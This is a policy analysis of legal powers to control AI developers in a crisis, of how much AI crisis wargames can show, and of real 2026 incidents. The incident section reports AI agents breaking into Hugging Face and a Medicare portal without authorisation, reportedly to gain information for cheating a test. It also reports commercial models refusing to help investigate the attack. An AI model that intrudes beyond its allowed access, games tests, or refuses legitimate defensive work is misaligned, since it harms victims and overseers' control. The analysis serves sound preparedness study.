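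The original Defense Production Act gave the government power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A player who proposes to nationalise an AI laboratory by executive order has therefore found a real gap in the president's legal authority.

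Short of ownership, how much could the government force a developer to do? A dispute in February 2026 gave lawyers a reason to work this out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several demands that the government might make:

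- It can demand to be served first. This is well established, and agencies regularly use it for software.
- It might demand the existing model without the company's usage restrictions. The government would call this the same product on different terms, while the company would call it a product that it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the act slightly favours the government.
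- It might demand that the company retrain the model. That looks much more like a new product, and the act doesn't clearly say that a company must make one. Forced retraining would also raise free-speech questions that no court has settled.

The same distinctions apply in a crisis. Officials can probably require a developer to give them priority if they want it to look for flaws in power-grid software with the model it already sells. If they want its engineers to build a new tool that searches for rogue agents, the company can by default refuse, because the regulations let it reject an order for an item it does not supply. The Commerce Department can direct otherwise, though the company could then dispute whether the act allows this.

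Under the major questions doctrine, American courts also doubt claims of vast power that rest on vague statutory wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Lawyers disagree about how often presidents have used the broadest part of Title I, the power to allocate goods and services. The Institute says that no president has used it since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

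A government may be able to act even when its legal authority is uncertain. Because the DPA carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply with an order under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Even if the court then blocks the government's order, those days may be enough to contain an attack. The threat of an order may also be enough to make a company comply, which is useful in a real emergency but worrying in an ordinary contract dispute.

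### Model weights before and after publication

For an open-weight model, when the government acts matters more than which statute it uses. Before publication, Commerce could add the weights to its control list or notify the developer by letter that exporting them requires a licence. Such a letter can take effect immediately, as one to Nvidia did in August 2022 when it imposed a licence requirement on exports of certain chips to China and Russia.

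A ban on publication would face a constitutional challenge, because in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. The Institute sees a stronger argument for restricting weights, because they tell a computer what to do but no human can read them. Once anyone can download the weights freely, the export regulations generally no longer apply. The government could then change the regulations, but no law would enable it to recall the copies already downloaded.

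### A statute that may expire during the crisis

Much of the DPA is temporary, which scenario writers easily overlook. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. An August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and the President signed the stopgap package on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about cyberattacks, also expires on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), and so does the government's funding. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecasts either a large year-end package or more temporary extensions, and describes a partial shutdown as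 possible.

Some provisions of the Defense Production Act would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the permanent ones, which include section 708 on voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investments. The powers to demand information and to have government orders filled first would both lapse. A government could therefore lose its ability to compel AI companies while still being able to make agreements with them.

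Section 708 deserves more attention than players give it. Competing companies usually hesitate to coordinate because antitrust law may forbid it. If the President approves a voluntary agreement under section 708, the companies gain a defence against antitrust suits for actions they take under the agreement. The Institute suggests that AI companies could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to pause together. Officials can't negotiate one in a two-hour meeting, but they could prepare one in advance.

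### The European Union

The European Commission has clearer power over AI models than the US President does, but less power over almost everything else in a crisis. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91), conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92), and request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

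These powers are new, and the act sets no emergency timetable for them. The Commission must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting measures. Officials could hurry both steps, but a fine would do little to deter a company that expects to recover its costs before the case ends.

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of the member states, and Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still applies to a company whose ordinary commercial model has become a security problem, but the Commission cannot send police to a data centre or order a counterattack.

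| Action | What the Commission can do | What is left to national governments |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain technical information | Demand documents; evaluate the model | Use intelligence and police powers under national law |
| Stop a model's deployment | Request its restriction, withdrawal or recall | Act on national security grounds, with some legal risk |
| Isolate a data centre | Nothing under the AI Act | Give binding instructions under cybersecurity law, or use emergency law |
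| Shut down connected machines | Little that works within hours | Use transport, product-safety and emergency law |
| Fund or take over a project | Approve or block state aid | Provide the money; nationalise under national law |
| Restrict an open-weight model | The same requests as for other models, but copies remain | Police criminal use |

In the FlowGPT exercise, a cabinet hesitated to act against a national champion that it had funded. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it may not have invested in the developer. Without acting against the company itself, the cabinet could give the Commission its evidence and ask for an Article 92 evaluation, but it would lose control of the timing.

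The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, lets national authorities give binding instructions to important operators, including cloud and data-centre companies. But these companies answer mainly to the country where they have their main EU establishment. If a data centre in the Netherlands belongs to a company based in Ireland, the Dutch cabinet may have to ask the Irish government for help or fall back on its own emergency law. The power exists, but it is unclear which government is responsible for acting. The two governments could agree on a procedure beforehand.

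### State laws and voluntary promises

American states have created some of the reporting duties that federal law lacks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

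In Robot Insurgency, a week passes between the two turns, so a 15-day report could arrive after both meetings, while a 24-hour or 72-hour report would reach a state office before the second. The President's advisers might still not see it, but a federal agency could fix this by arranging for the states to forward urgent reports. The duty to report also depends on the developer knowing that its model is involved, which took a week to establish in that scenario. Neither state law was written to let a governor shut down a model in an emergency.

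The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no legal duty. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could still help in an emergency, because someone who already knows a company's systems can answer questions sooner than an official who doesn't. But the company decides whether the government may talk to the auditor. A section 708 agreement could set a procedure for those conversations and provide antitrust protection, but it would also require the companies' consent.

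Secrecy further weakens the voluntary arrangements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the President in September to publish the framework under which the government reviews new models. There are good reasons to keep test results confidential, but there seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, since state officials and infrastructure operators would need to know it in a crisis.

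### Settling emergency powers in advance

People who want to prepare legal powers before a crisis argue mainly that governments could then respond faster. They also expect a government without a prepared law to improvise a worse one. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should think through a loss of control in advance and have plans ready. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, want the White House to draft a plan for mandatory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary cooperation fails, and contingency plans that would let it act faster. They also warn that a badly handled incident could lead to a backlash, as nuclear accidents did for nuclear power.

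Much of this concerns plans rather than legal powers, and few critics would object to a plan. Disagreement is more serious over proposals to use a broad statute or write a new one. The Center for American Progress lists both the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the tools the White House could use on AI. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* argues that the DPA does much more than let the government commandeer factories.

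Critics see this breadth as the danger. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that a wartime law has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to subsidise favoured industries. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warns against open-ended grants of power, comparing the act to the 2001 authorisation for the war on terror. It also quotes a former Senate committee chairman who called the act potentially the most dangerous American law. President Biden used the act only to collect reports, but *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion article in The Hill, accused him of bypassing Congress, and members of a House committee disagreed over whether his order was legal (The Washington Times, 2024).

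The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic strengthens the critics' case, because nobody had declared an emergency and the dispute was about contract terms that the Pentagon had originally accepted. But the threat also shows the risk of Congress leaving the rules vague. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should decide what the military may do with AI. A narrow law written in calm conditions might well protect companies better than the present broad one.

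A bill before Congress would narrow the DPA by letting the President use Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also extend the act to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in August it still had no counterpart in the Senate. The restriction would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, but perhaps only slightly, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

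Limits on the order itself would probably protect people better than stricter conditions for issuing it. Congress could authorise the government to isolate a named facility for, say, 72 hours, with an extension only if a judge agrees, compensation for owners and customers, and a public report afterwards. That would cover the first days of a crisis like Robot Insurgency without giving the President control over the AI industry. Critics could reply that governments tend to renew emergency measures, and that judges rarely overrule a president who cites secret intelligence. An organiser could test a draft of such a law by giving it to two groups. In one, the President wants to contain an attack. In the other, the President also wants to punish a company that has criticised the government, and the players find out which clauses, if any, make that harder.

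## How far the results can be trusted

Anyone who cites an exercise to support a new law, office or budget is making a claim about the world beyond the exercise. One group of players can show that a problem is possible, provided readers can follow the reasoning. Showing that a government would behave as the players did requires far more evidence, and no published exercise on rapid AI progress has come close to providing it.

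| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the published exercises offer |
|---|---|---|
| "This problem can arise" | One session and an argument that others can check | Enough for most findings |
| "Players often raise it" | A count of the groups that raised it without a prompt | Counts for many Robot Insurgency findings, but no separation of prompted and unprompted ideas |
| "Officials often raise it" | The same count, from serving officials in the offices that would respond | The three European sessions come closest, since only senior officials played |
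| "It slows the response" | A comparison of groups that did or did not face the problem, assigned at random | No such comparison in RAND's reports |
| "This plan would help" | A comparison of groups with and without the plan, then a trial with real staff and equipment | A proposal by Smith and colleagues to try this in future runs |
| "The government would act this way" | A record of correct forecasts of real decisions | None |

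In Robot Insurgency, only one of the four groups called for secure communications. This establishes that the problem can arise, but it is almost no evidence that officials would usually think of it. The lack of evidence may itself be a reason to put secure communications in a plan.

How much evidence a planner needs also depends on how much harm would result from acting on a mistaken claim. If a contact list costs $10,000 to compile and would save $10 million in a crisis, it is worth having as long as the chance of needing it is above one in a thousand, so a plausible argument is enough. A law that lets the President disconnect private data centres could do much more harm if the players were wrong, so legislators should ask for better evidence than four discussions.

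### Preparedness and prediction

Organisers answer most criticism of their evidence by saying that they aim at preparedness, not prediction. The political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue similarly in *Wargaming for International Relations research*. They advise designers to strive for realism instead of prediction, and think games are better at explaining why an outcome came about than at forecasting it. In *Article Review 157*, a review of their article, Tecott (2022) objects that explanation and prediction are hard to separate, because a researcher who learns what causes a behaviour can also predict it better, at least probabilistically.

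Her objection applies to preparedness too. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a discreet back channel to Beijing. Their advice relies on two forecasts, that American officials would use the channel in a crisis and that somebody in Beijing would answer. The organisers' reply is still partly right, because a planner only needs to know that officials might hesitate and that hesitation would be damaging. But a department with money for one playbook has to predict, however roughly, which gap is more likely to matter.

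Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue for games on the grounds of ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in real life. They expect it from games for four reasons: games absorb players more than questionnaires do, experienced players resemble real decision-makers, players have to deal with one another, and they face the consequences of their own choices. Players in RAND's committee exercises deal with one another, and the exercises have the first two features to some extent. But the story is fixed, so players don't face the consequences of their choices. An organiser who cites this literature to support a fixed-story exercise is therefore relying partly on arguments about a different kind of game.

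Tecott also advises researchers not to use games where real data is readily available. In early 2025 there was hardly any data on AI agents that attack computer systems without orders, but there is some now.

### Where bias can enter

People RAND recruited through their work on AI or through its own contacts are probably more inclined than their colleagues to take a rogue AI seriously, and an official who considers AGI a distraction is unlikely to spend two hours on it. Smith and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that varied backgrounds bring out more issues when nobody is sure what to look for. This is a good defence of the list of ideas, but it doesn't show how many officials share them.

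Seventeen officials were among the people who filled the 50 places. The former officials generally had at least five years in senior roles, and in two of the four groups, current or former principals played positions they knew firsthand. A former deputy secretary knows how a Principals Committee argues and what it asks for. But departments reorganise, and somebody who left two years ago may report a gap that the department has since closed, or count on an office that no longer exists.

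The briefing can also suggest the answer. In RAND's outline of the first turn, the purpose of the proposed shutdown is "to contain AI agents", although the players do not yet know who is responsible. Given this hint and their invitation to an exercise on AGI, it is not surprising that players suspected a rogue AI. A two-hour session does need a starting point, but the organisers could test the hint's effect by leaving it out of the briefing for half of the groups.

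Tecott worries about adjudicators, the people who decide what happens when players' moves conflict. They work under time pressure, nobody sees their reasoning, and some push the game towards the lesson they want to teach. These problems affect games between rival teams most, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge many of them. RAND's exercise largely avoids them because its story is fixed and nobody has to rule on outcomes, though the facilitator still decides who speaks and which idea the group pursues. If organisers rotated facilitators and published who led each session, readers could check whether a finding appears only under one facilitator.

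Two hours of play also represent a week or more of crisis. Players cannot call their departments, so "we don't know" may mean only that nobody in the room knows. But they also receive a finished intelligence briefing in the first few minutes, while a real committee might wait days for one. The compressed schedule can therefore make a government look worse or better informed than it would be. That seems acceptable for a short exercise that RAND can repeat, but the sessions don't show how long a real decision would take.

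Nobody in the room risks a career or a life. Tecott thinks it is a leap to assume that players would think like policymakers who face the destruction of cities. Players may be readier to recommend disconnecting a power grid because no hospital will lose power. They may also argue more honestly because no journalist will hear what they said. Correcting for these differences by assuming that officials would be more cautious in a real crisis would also be a guess.

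RAND designed the scenario, ran it and judged what it had revealed. Analysts who watched the sessions have an advantage, since they remember tone and hesitation that written notes omit. But judges often disagree even about simpler material. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, asked five people to read how eight real disputes had ended and to score 31 possible forecasts for usefulness. Their agreement was about 0.25, where zero is chance and one is complete agreement. Readers could better judge how solid RAND's headings are if two analysts sorted the same notes separately and published how often they agreed.

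Most of RAND's runs were still unpublished in October 2025, and unpublished runs are harder to judge. More reports have followed, and some of the delay comes from RAND's practice of reporting scenario by scenario. Still, a reader cannot tell whether the scenarios published first were the ones with the clearest findings, or whether some groups handled a crisis without much trouble. Medical researchers register trials to address the same problem, and a public list of runs would settle it here if it gave each run's date, scenario, number of players and number of serving officials.

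### The arithmetic of a few runs

Suppose the sessions were drawn at random from all possible sessions with the same scenario, format and kind of player, and that players raise a certain theme in a share p of those possible sessions. The chance that players raise it in all n sessions drawn is then pⁿ. If they do, the lowest p that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level satisfies pⁿ = 0.05.

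| Sessions, all of which raise the theme | Lowest true rate still compatible | A series of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | The one Robot Insurgency group in which every player was a current or former official |
| 3 | 37% | The European cabinets |
| 4 | 47% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | 61% | Two Moonshots |
| 10 | 74% | Viral Uplift |
| 29 | 90% | — |
| 59 | 95% | — |

All four Robot Insurgency groups debated who was behind the attack. By this calculation, the question might come up in slightly fewer than half of all such sessions. The true figure is probably much higher, since common sense suggests that almost any group would ask who attacked it, but that estimate rests on common sense, and the results from four groups add little to it.

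The frequency of less regular themes is even more uncertain. Two of the four groups discussed what to tell the public. With the same 5% limit at each end, that result is compatible with any rate from about 10% to 90%. A theme that none of the four groups mentioned could still come up in up to 53% of sessions. An after-action report that lists seven missing capabilities could therefore have left out an eighth that half of all groups would have named.

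The calculation uses the number of sessions. Using the 50 players instead would be a mistake because players hear one another. Once one player has asked about backup systems, the other dozen can no longer provide independent evidence that those systems are needed.

Groups in real sessions are not chosen at random, and this can distort the results more than the small number of runs does. Suppose that half of all possible groups consist of people who follow AI closely, and that 90% of these groups would raise a certain theme, compared with 20% of the other groups. The true rate is then 55%. If only the first kind of group is invited, there is a 35% chance that all ten of ten runs raise the theme, and the table would then give a rate of at least 74%. If groups were chosen at random, this would happen in about one of every 400 sets of ten runs. More runs with the same kind of group would make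 the problem worse, because they would narrow the estimate around 90% instead of 55%.

Analysts also pick their themes after reading the notes. If they could recognise 50 themes, each of which comes up in half of all sessions, about three would appear in all four runs of an exercise by luck. With ten runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of any theme appearing in every run by luck. This is a good reason to prefer findings from Viral Uplift's ten runs (119 players, with no published count of officials) over those from Robot Insurgency's four, provided that RAND's analysts report how many of the ten runs each point came up in.

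Even 59 runs of Robot Insurgency would mainly show how people react to that particular game. The other methods that Bartels recommends would help, because their strengths can make up for a game's weaknesses. For AI, researchers might compare what players said about attribution with how long agencies have taken to attribute earlier cyberattacks.

### Experiments with people and with language models

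Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, directly tested whether role-play can forecast real decisions. He gave university students descriptions of real disputes with the names and details disguised. Each student played one of the people involved, and the group acted out the dispute until it reached a decision, which counted as a forecast. Other students and specialists in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) read the same descriptions and picked the most likely outcome from a list of three to six.

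Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, began with six conflicts and 21 game theorists, and found role-play the most accurate method. Critics suggested that he had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. For the 2005 study he therefore added three of kinds that game theorists had themselves chosen to forecast, and dropped one of the original six because it involved no interaction between parties. The combined results for the eight conflicts, averaged so that each conflict counts equally, were as follows:

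| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students using their own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Picking at random | — | 28% |

Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. It did best on a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria nearly went to war over water from the Euphrates, with 90% of the role-plays ending as the real dispute did. When Green took the most common result for each conflict, role-play was right in seven of the eight and the game theorists in three. Before seeing any results, 77 people interested in conflicts gave median accuracy estimates of 40% for role-play by novices and 50% for game theorists.

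These figures are impressive, but the sample is small. By the calculation used for the exercises, seven out of eight is compatible with a true success rate as low as 53%. Green points out that he cannot show that the eight conflicts are typical, and that in all but two cases the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict ended. There is no such list for an AI crisis. One of the parties might also be an AI system, and no study has established that a person can predict what an AI system will do by playing its role.

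Green's work supports AI exercises in which somebody plays each side. Nobody plays China in Robot Insurgency, so players who predict Beijing's reaction are using ordinary expert judgement. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts made this way by experts with 169 by novices. The experts were little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and longer experience did not help. People are often advised to put themselves in the other side's shoes. Green's *Role Thinking* treats this as a separate method from acting out a conflict, and tests it on nine disputes. The research that Avin and colleagues cite in support of Intelligence Rising found acting out much more accurate.

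Green's role-players were students, and they forecast well. For predicting how a bargaining contest between two governments ends, a dozen graduate students who play both sides may be more useful than a dozen former officials who discuss it from only one. But a student cannot tell an organiser whether the Treasury has already drafted the order everybody is asking for. The exercises with officials are mostly about such gaps in preparation, and Green's results have little bearing on them.

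An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that most wargames cannot show that one thing caused another, because they only describe what players did or, at best, show that two things occurred together. A different design can test causes, even with experienced players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security (the summary doesn't say how many were serving or former officials). The organisers varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI, and found no observable effect on the players' strategy. An ordinary discussion among the same people would probably not have produced this result.

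RAND could run a trial of this kind on attribution. Only half of the groups would learn in the first turn who had launched the attack, and the organisers would record whether each group agreed on a recommendation within, say, 40 minutes. With four groups on each side, the result would be persuasive only if all four informed groups agreed in time and none of the others did. Chance alone would produce that split once in 70 trials. If one uninformed group also agreed in time, the figure would rise to one in 14. The trial would need eight sessions, and RAND has already held more than that of Viral Uplift.

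Using language models as players avoids the problem of small samples, because they can play the same game many times. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe software called Snow Globe, in which models play every role and decide what happens. They used it to simulate a crisis between two invented countries that both want the same province, and ran each version 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in four when one leader was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities too much.

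Their caution is sensible, because a thousand such runs would only give a very precise estimate of how a particular model continues a story. Lamparth and colleagues ran a better check, putting human experts and language models through the same game, but those models are now outdated, so the comparison would need repeating with current ones. Even close agreement would show only that a model answers as experts do in a game, and the experts' answers themselves still need testing. For now, automated play seems most useful before a session. An organiser can run a draft scenario 20 times overnight and learn, for example, that every group will spend the first turn asking about a detail missing from the briefing.

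### Two real incidents in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face and into an Australian government website. The exercises can be compared with these two real incidents, at least on who knew what and when.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model was behind it, and that it had informed law enforcement. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's Reuters report, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. According to their sources, OpenAI realised only after the disclosure that its own agent was responsible, its staff found the evidence in company logs on 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. OpenAI made the matter public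 on 21 July.

OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies, but did not say which. OpenAI writes that its security team discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when the two teams connected. In both versions, Hugging Face found the break-in and OpenAI identified the agent. Neither shows whether OpenAI would have searched its logs so soon without Hugging Face's announcement. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner*, report that by 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion, an OpenAI team had noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

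The Australian case took longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed earlier training after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds the date the national cyber centre learned of the incident.

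| Date in Australia | Who learned what | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody notices the agent's access | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
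| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

(The Prime Minister's figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.)

About 90% of the delay occurred before the government had received anything to act on. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

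The exercises were partly right about attribution. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and finding out took about a week, as it does in Robot Insurgency. But the answer came from a developer's logs, while the players had mostly wanted the government to get better at tracing attacks. They recognised that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks, but Hugging Face, the owner in this case, didn't have the answer either. Requiring developers to search their records when someone reports an attack by an unknown agent might have saved more time than another team of government analysts.

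Events have also supported players' concern about depending on AI companies. The European cabinets complained that they had only the developer's assessment of the risk, and the Australian government did not know about the incident until the developer wrote to it. Canadian participants had proposed incident reports modelled on those used in aviation, and Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

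Hugging Face also used AI to detect the attack and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which supports the players who wanted AI-enabled defences. But the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. This problem does not appear among RAND's key issues, missing capabilities or playbooks.

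Other parts of the exercises look quite different from the real events. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 deaths, and everyone in the room immediately knows there is a crisis. Neither real incident caused visible harm of that kind, and in Australia nobody on the government's side noticed anything for 83 days. A tabletop exercise cannot easily reveal a failure to notice an incident, because the organisers hand every inject directly to the people who need it, and no player has had to find the first briefing in a public inbox that somebody checks once a day. To test whether staff would notice a message there, an agency would have to send a harmless one to its own address without warning them, and time the reply.

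China played no part in either case, and the agents had no mysterious goals. According to OpenAI, those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them cheat in a test. Hugging Face stopped them on its own systems. The two incidents make the first turn of Robot Insurgency somewhat more believable, since agents did attack without orders. They provide little support for the second turn, in which agents spread worldwide and nobody can stop them. They also don't show how a cabinet would decide, because the published accounts describe companies, agencies and officials passing on information, but no meeting of ministers under pressure.

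Even findings that match later events should be treated with some caution, because a reader who knows the outcome can usually find one that resembles it. The finding that it was hard to tell who was responsible, for example, would fit most cyberattacks of the past thirty years. Organisers could make the comparison fairer by including in each report a few forecasts that events could prove wrong, such as that the developer will identify a rogue agent before any government does, or that a national cyber agency will hear of such an incident within three days. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If researchers could obtain the dates for even half of them, they could measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it, instead of asking players to guess.

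## Turning findings into changed plans

A finding changes a government's plans only when an office with the power to act on it takes responsibility for it. The US government's exercise doctrine, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, therefore calls for organisers to add an improvement plan to the after-action report. The plan lists a corrective action for each problem, with a responsible organisation, a contact person, a start date and a completion date.

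The standard template has no budget column. An office that receives a new task without a budget has to take staff from its other work, so it will probably put the task off. A commissioning office should give each entry a budget and a date for a second exercise that tests the fix. Without the second exercise, the responsible office can close the item by circulating a document that nobody has tried to use.

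Assigning a corrective action to a post instead of an individual also helps. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that growing technology outages led President Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. An action that depended on the old director's personal interest might not have survived the change.

### From "no agreed crisis threshold" to a tested rule

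The European cabinets, made up entirely of senior officials, spent part of their sessions debating whether they faced a national crisis. The table shows how an invented country with 200 hospitals and ten cyber response teams might act on that finding.

| Entry | What the improvement plan says |
|---|---|
| Finding | Ministers lost time because no rule said when the cabinet takes over from the cyber agency |
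| Owner | Head of the crisis unit in the interior ministry |
| Deadline | Draft rule in six weeks, cabinet approval in three months, second exercise in six months |
| Budget | Two officials for three months, and an hourly report from every hospital |
| Fix | A threshold that staff can check within an hour, and one named person who applies it |
| Test | A session in which the numbers rise past the threshold without anyone pointing it out |

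The crisis unit's first draft might set the threshold for declaring a crisis at three hospitals turning ambulances away. Suppose that on an ordinary day each hospital has a 1% chance of doing so for an unrelated reason, such as a full emergency department. The unit would then declare a false crisis on about 118 days a year. Raising the threshold to eight hospitals would reduce false alarms to about one every three years.

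Hospitals don't fill up independently, because a bad winter fills many of them at once. The unit should therefore also check the draft against several years of real records. It could then require signs of an intrusion at two or more of the eight hospitals. A second trigger, such as eight of the ten response teams already being at work, could cover attacks that don't affect hospitals.

The rule also has to name who can declare a crisis. The director of the cyber agency, or a deputy at night, could declare one for 48 hours, and the interior minister could then end or extend it. This would keep the first decision away from ministers who had funded the AI company involved. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now gives similar advice to individual organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that a CISA alert of 30 November 2026 urged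 them to designate people authorised to contain an attack and to exercise their response plans regularly.

In the second exercise, the organisers send hospital figures through the normal reporting system, and the number of affected hospitals rises from five to nine. The notetaker records how long after the eighth hospital the director declares a crisis. A second group gets a harder version: the number stops at six, but the attackers have entered the system that distributes blood to every hospital. If the director still waits for an eighth hospital before declaring a crisis, the rule needs a clause that allows judgement.

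The test may also reveal a problem that nobody raised in the first exercise. If the figures arrive four hours late because the attack has disabled hospital email, the crisis unit has to add reporting by telephone, set a new deadline and test again. The country then has a rule that works in an exercise. It is still uncertain whether a director would dare to use it in a real crisis, but the director will know whose decision it is.

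### Exercises that led to documents and purchases

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts from the US government, other governments and companies took part in the four-hour exercise, but does not give the number of officials. CISA kept the details of the simulated incident secret. From the exercise, the agency and the companies learned whom to contact at each other's offices.

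A second exercise followed in San Francisco that September, and CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. A CISA official had told Axios that lessons from the first session would inform the playbook, so the link between exercise and document is unusually clear. The playbook, a guide to voluntary cooperation, includes a checklist of what a company should report about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one. It also explains how CISA will analyse and share the information and which legal protections apply. It does not cover when a cabinet should meet or who may order a model to be switched off.

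Lucas, who supports the CISA programme behind the exercise, had doubts about its central question. In *Thoughts*, he argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem, because a cloud provider and a security company hold different data and face different risks. Companies may already have ways to report an incident but stay silent because they think the risks of reporting outweigh the benefits. If he is right, a checklist will mainly help companies that already wanted to report.

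There is little public evidence that companies still use the playbook. On 16 October 2026, CISA, the standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the frameworks behind them and does not include the playbook. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies that follow the practices would send information about rogue agents to centres at NIST and the National Security Agency, while legally required cyber incident reports go to CISA. A company whose agent breaks into another firm's network may therefore have to consult two sets of instructions. The playbook's legal protections also depend on the information-sharing law due to expire in December.

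The US Army moved faster. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for half a day. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the exercise's scenario, a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy's AI attacks Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The executives proposed remedies, and officers and officials questioned them. The Army does not say how many officers and officials took part.

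Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army planned to buy some of the suggested tools quickly, with money it had set aside beforehand, and to test them in two cyber defence units. The Army set a deadline of 30 to 90 days for pilots. Both accounts appeared within about a week of the exercise, so they cover the Army's intentions but not what the two units had received by the end of July.

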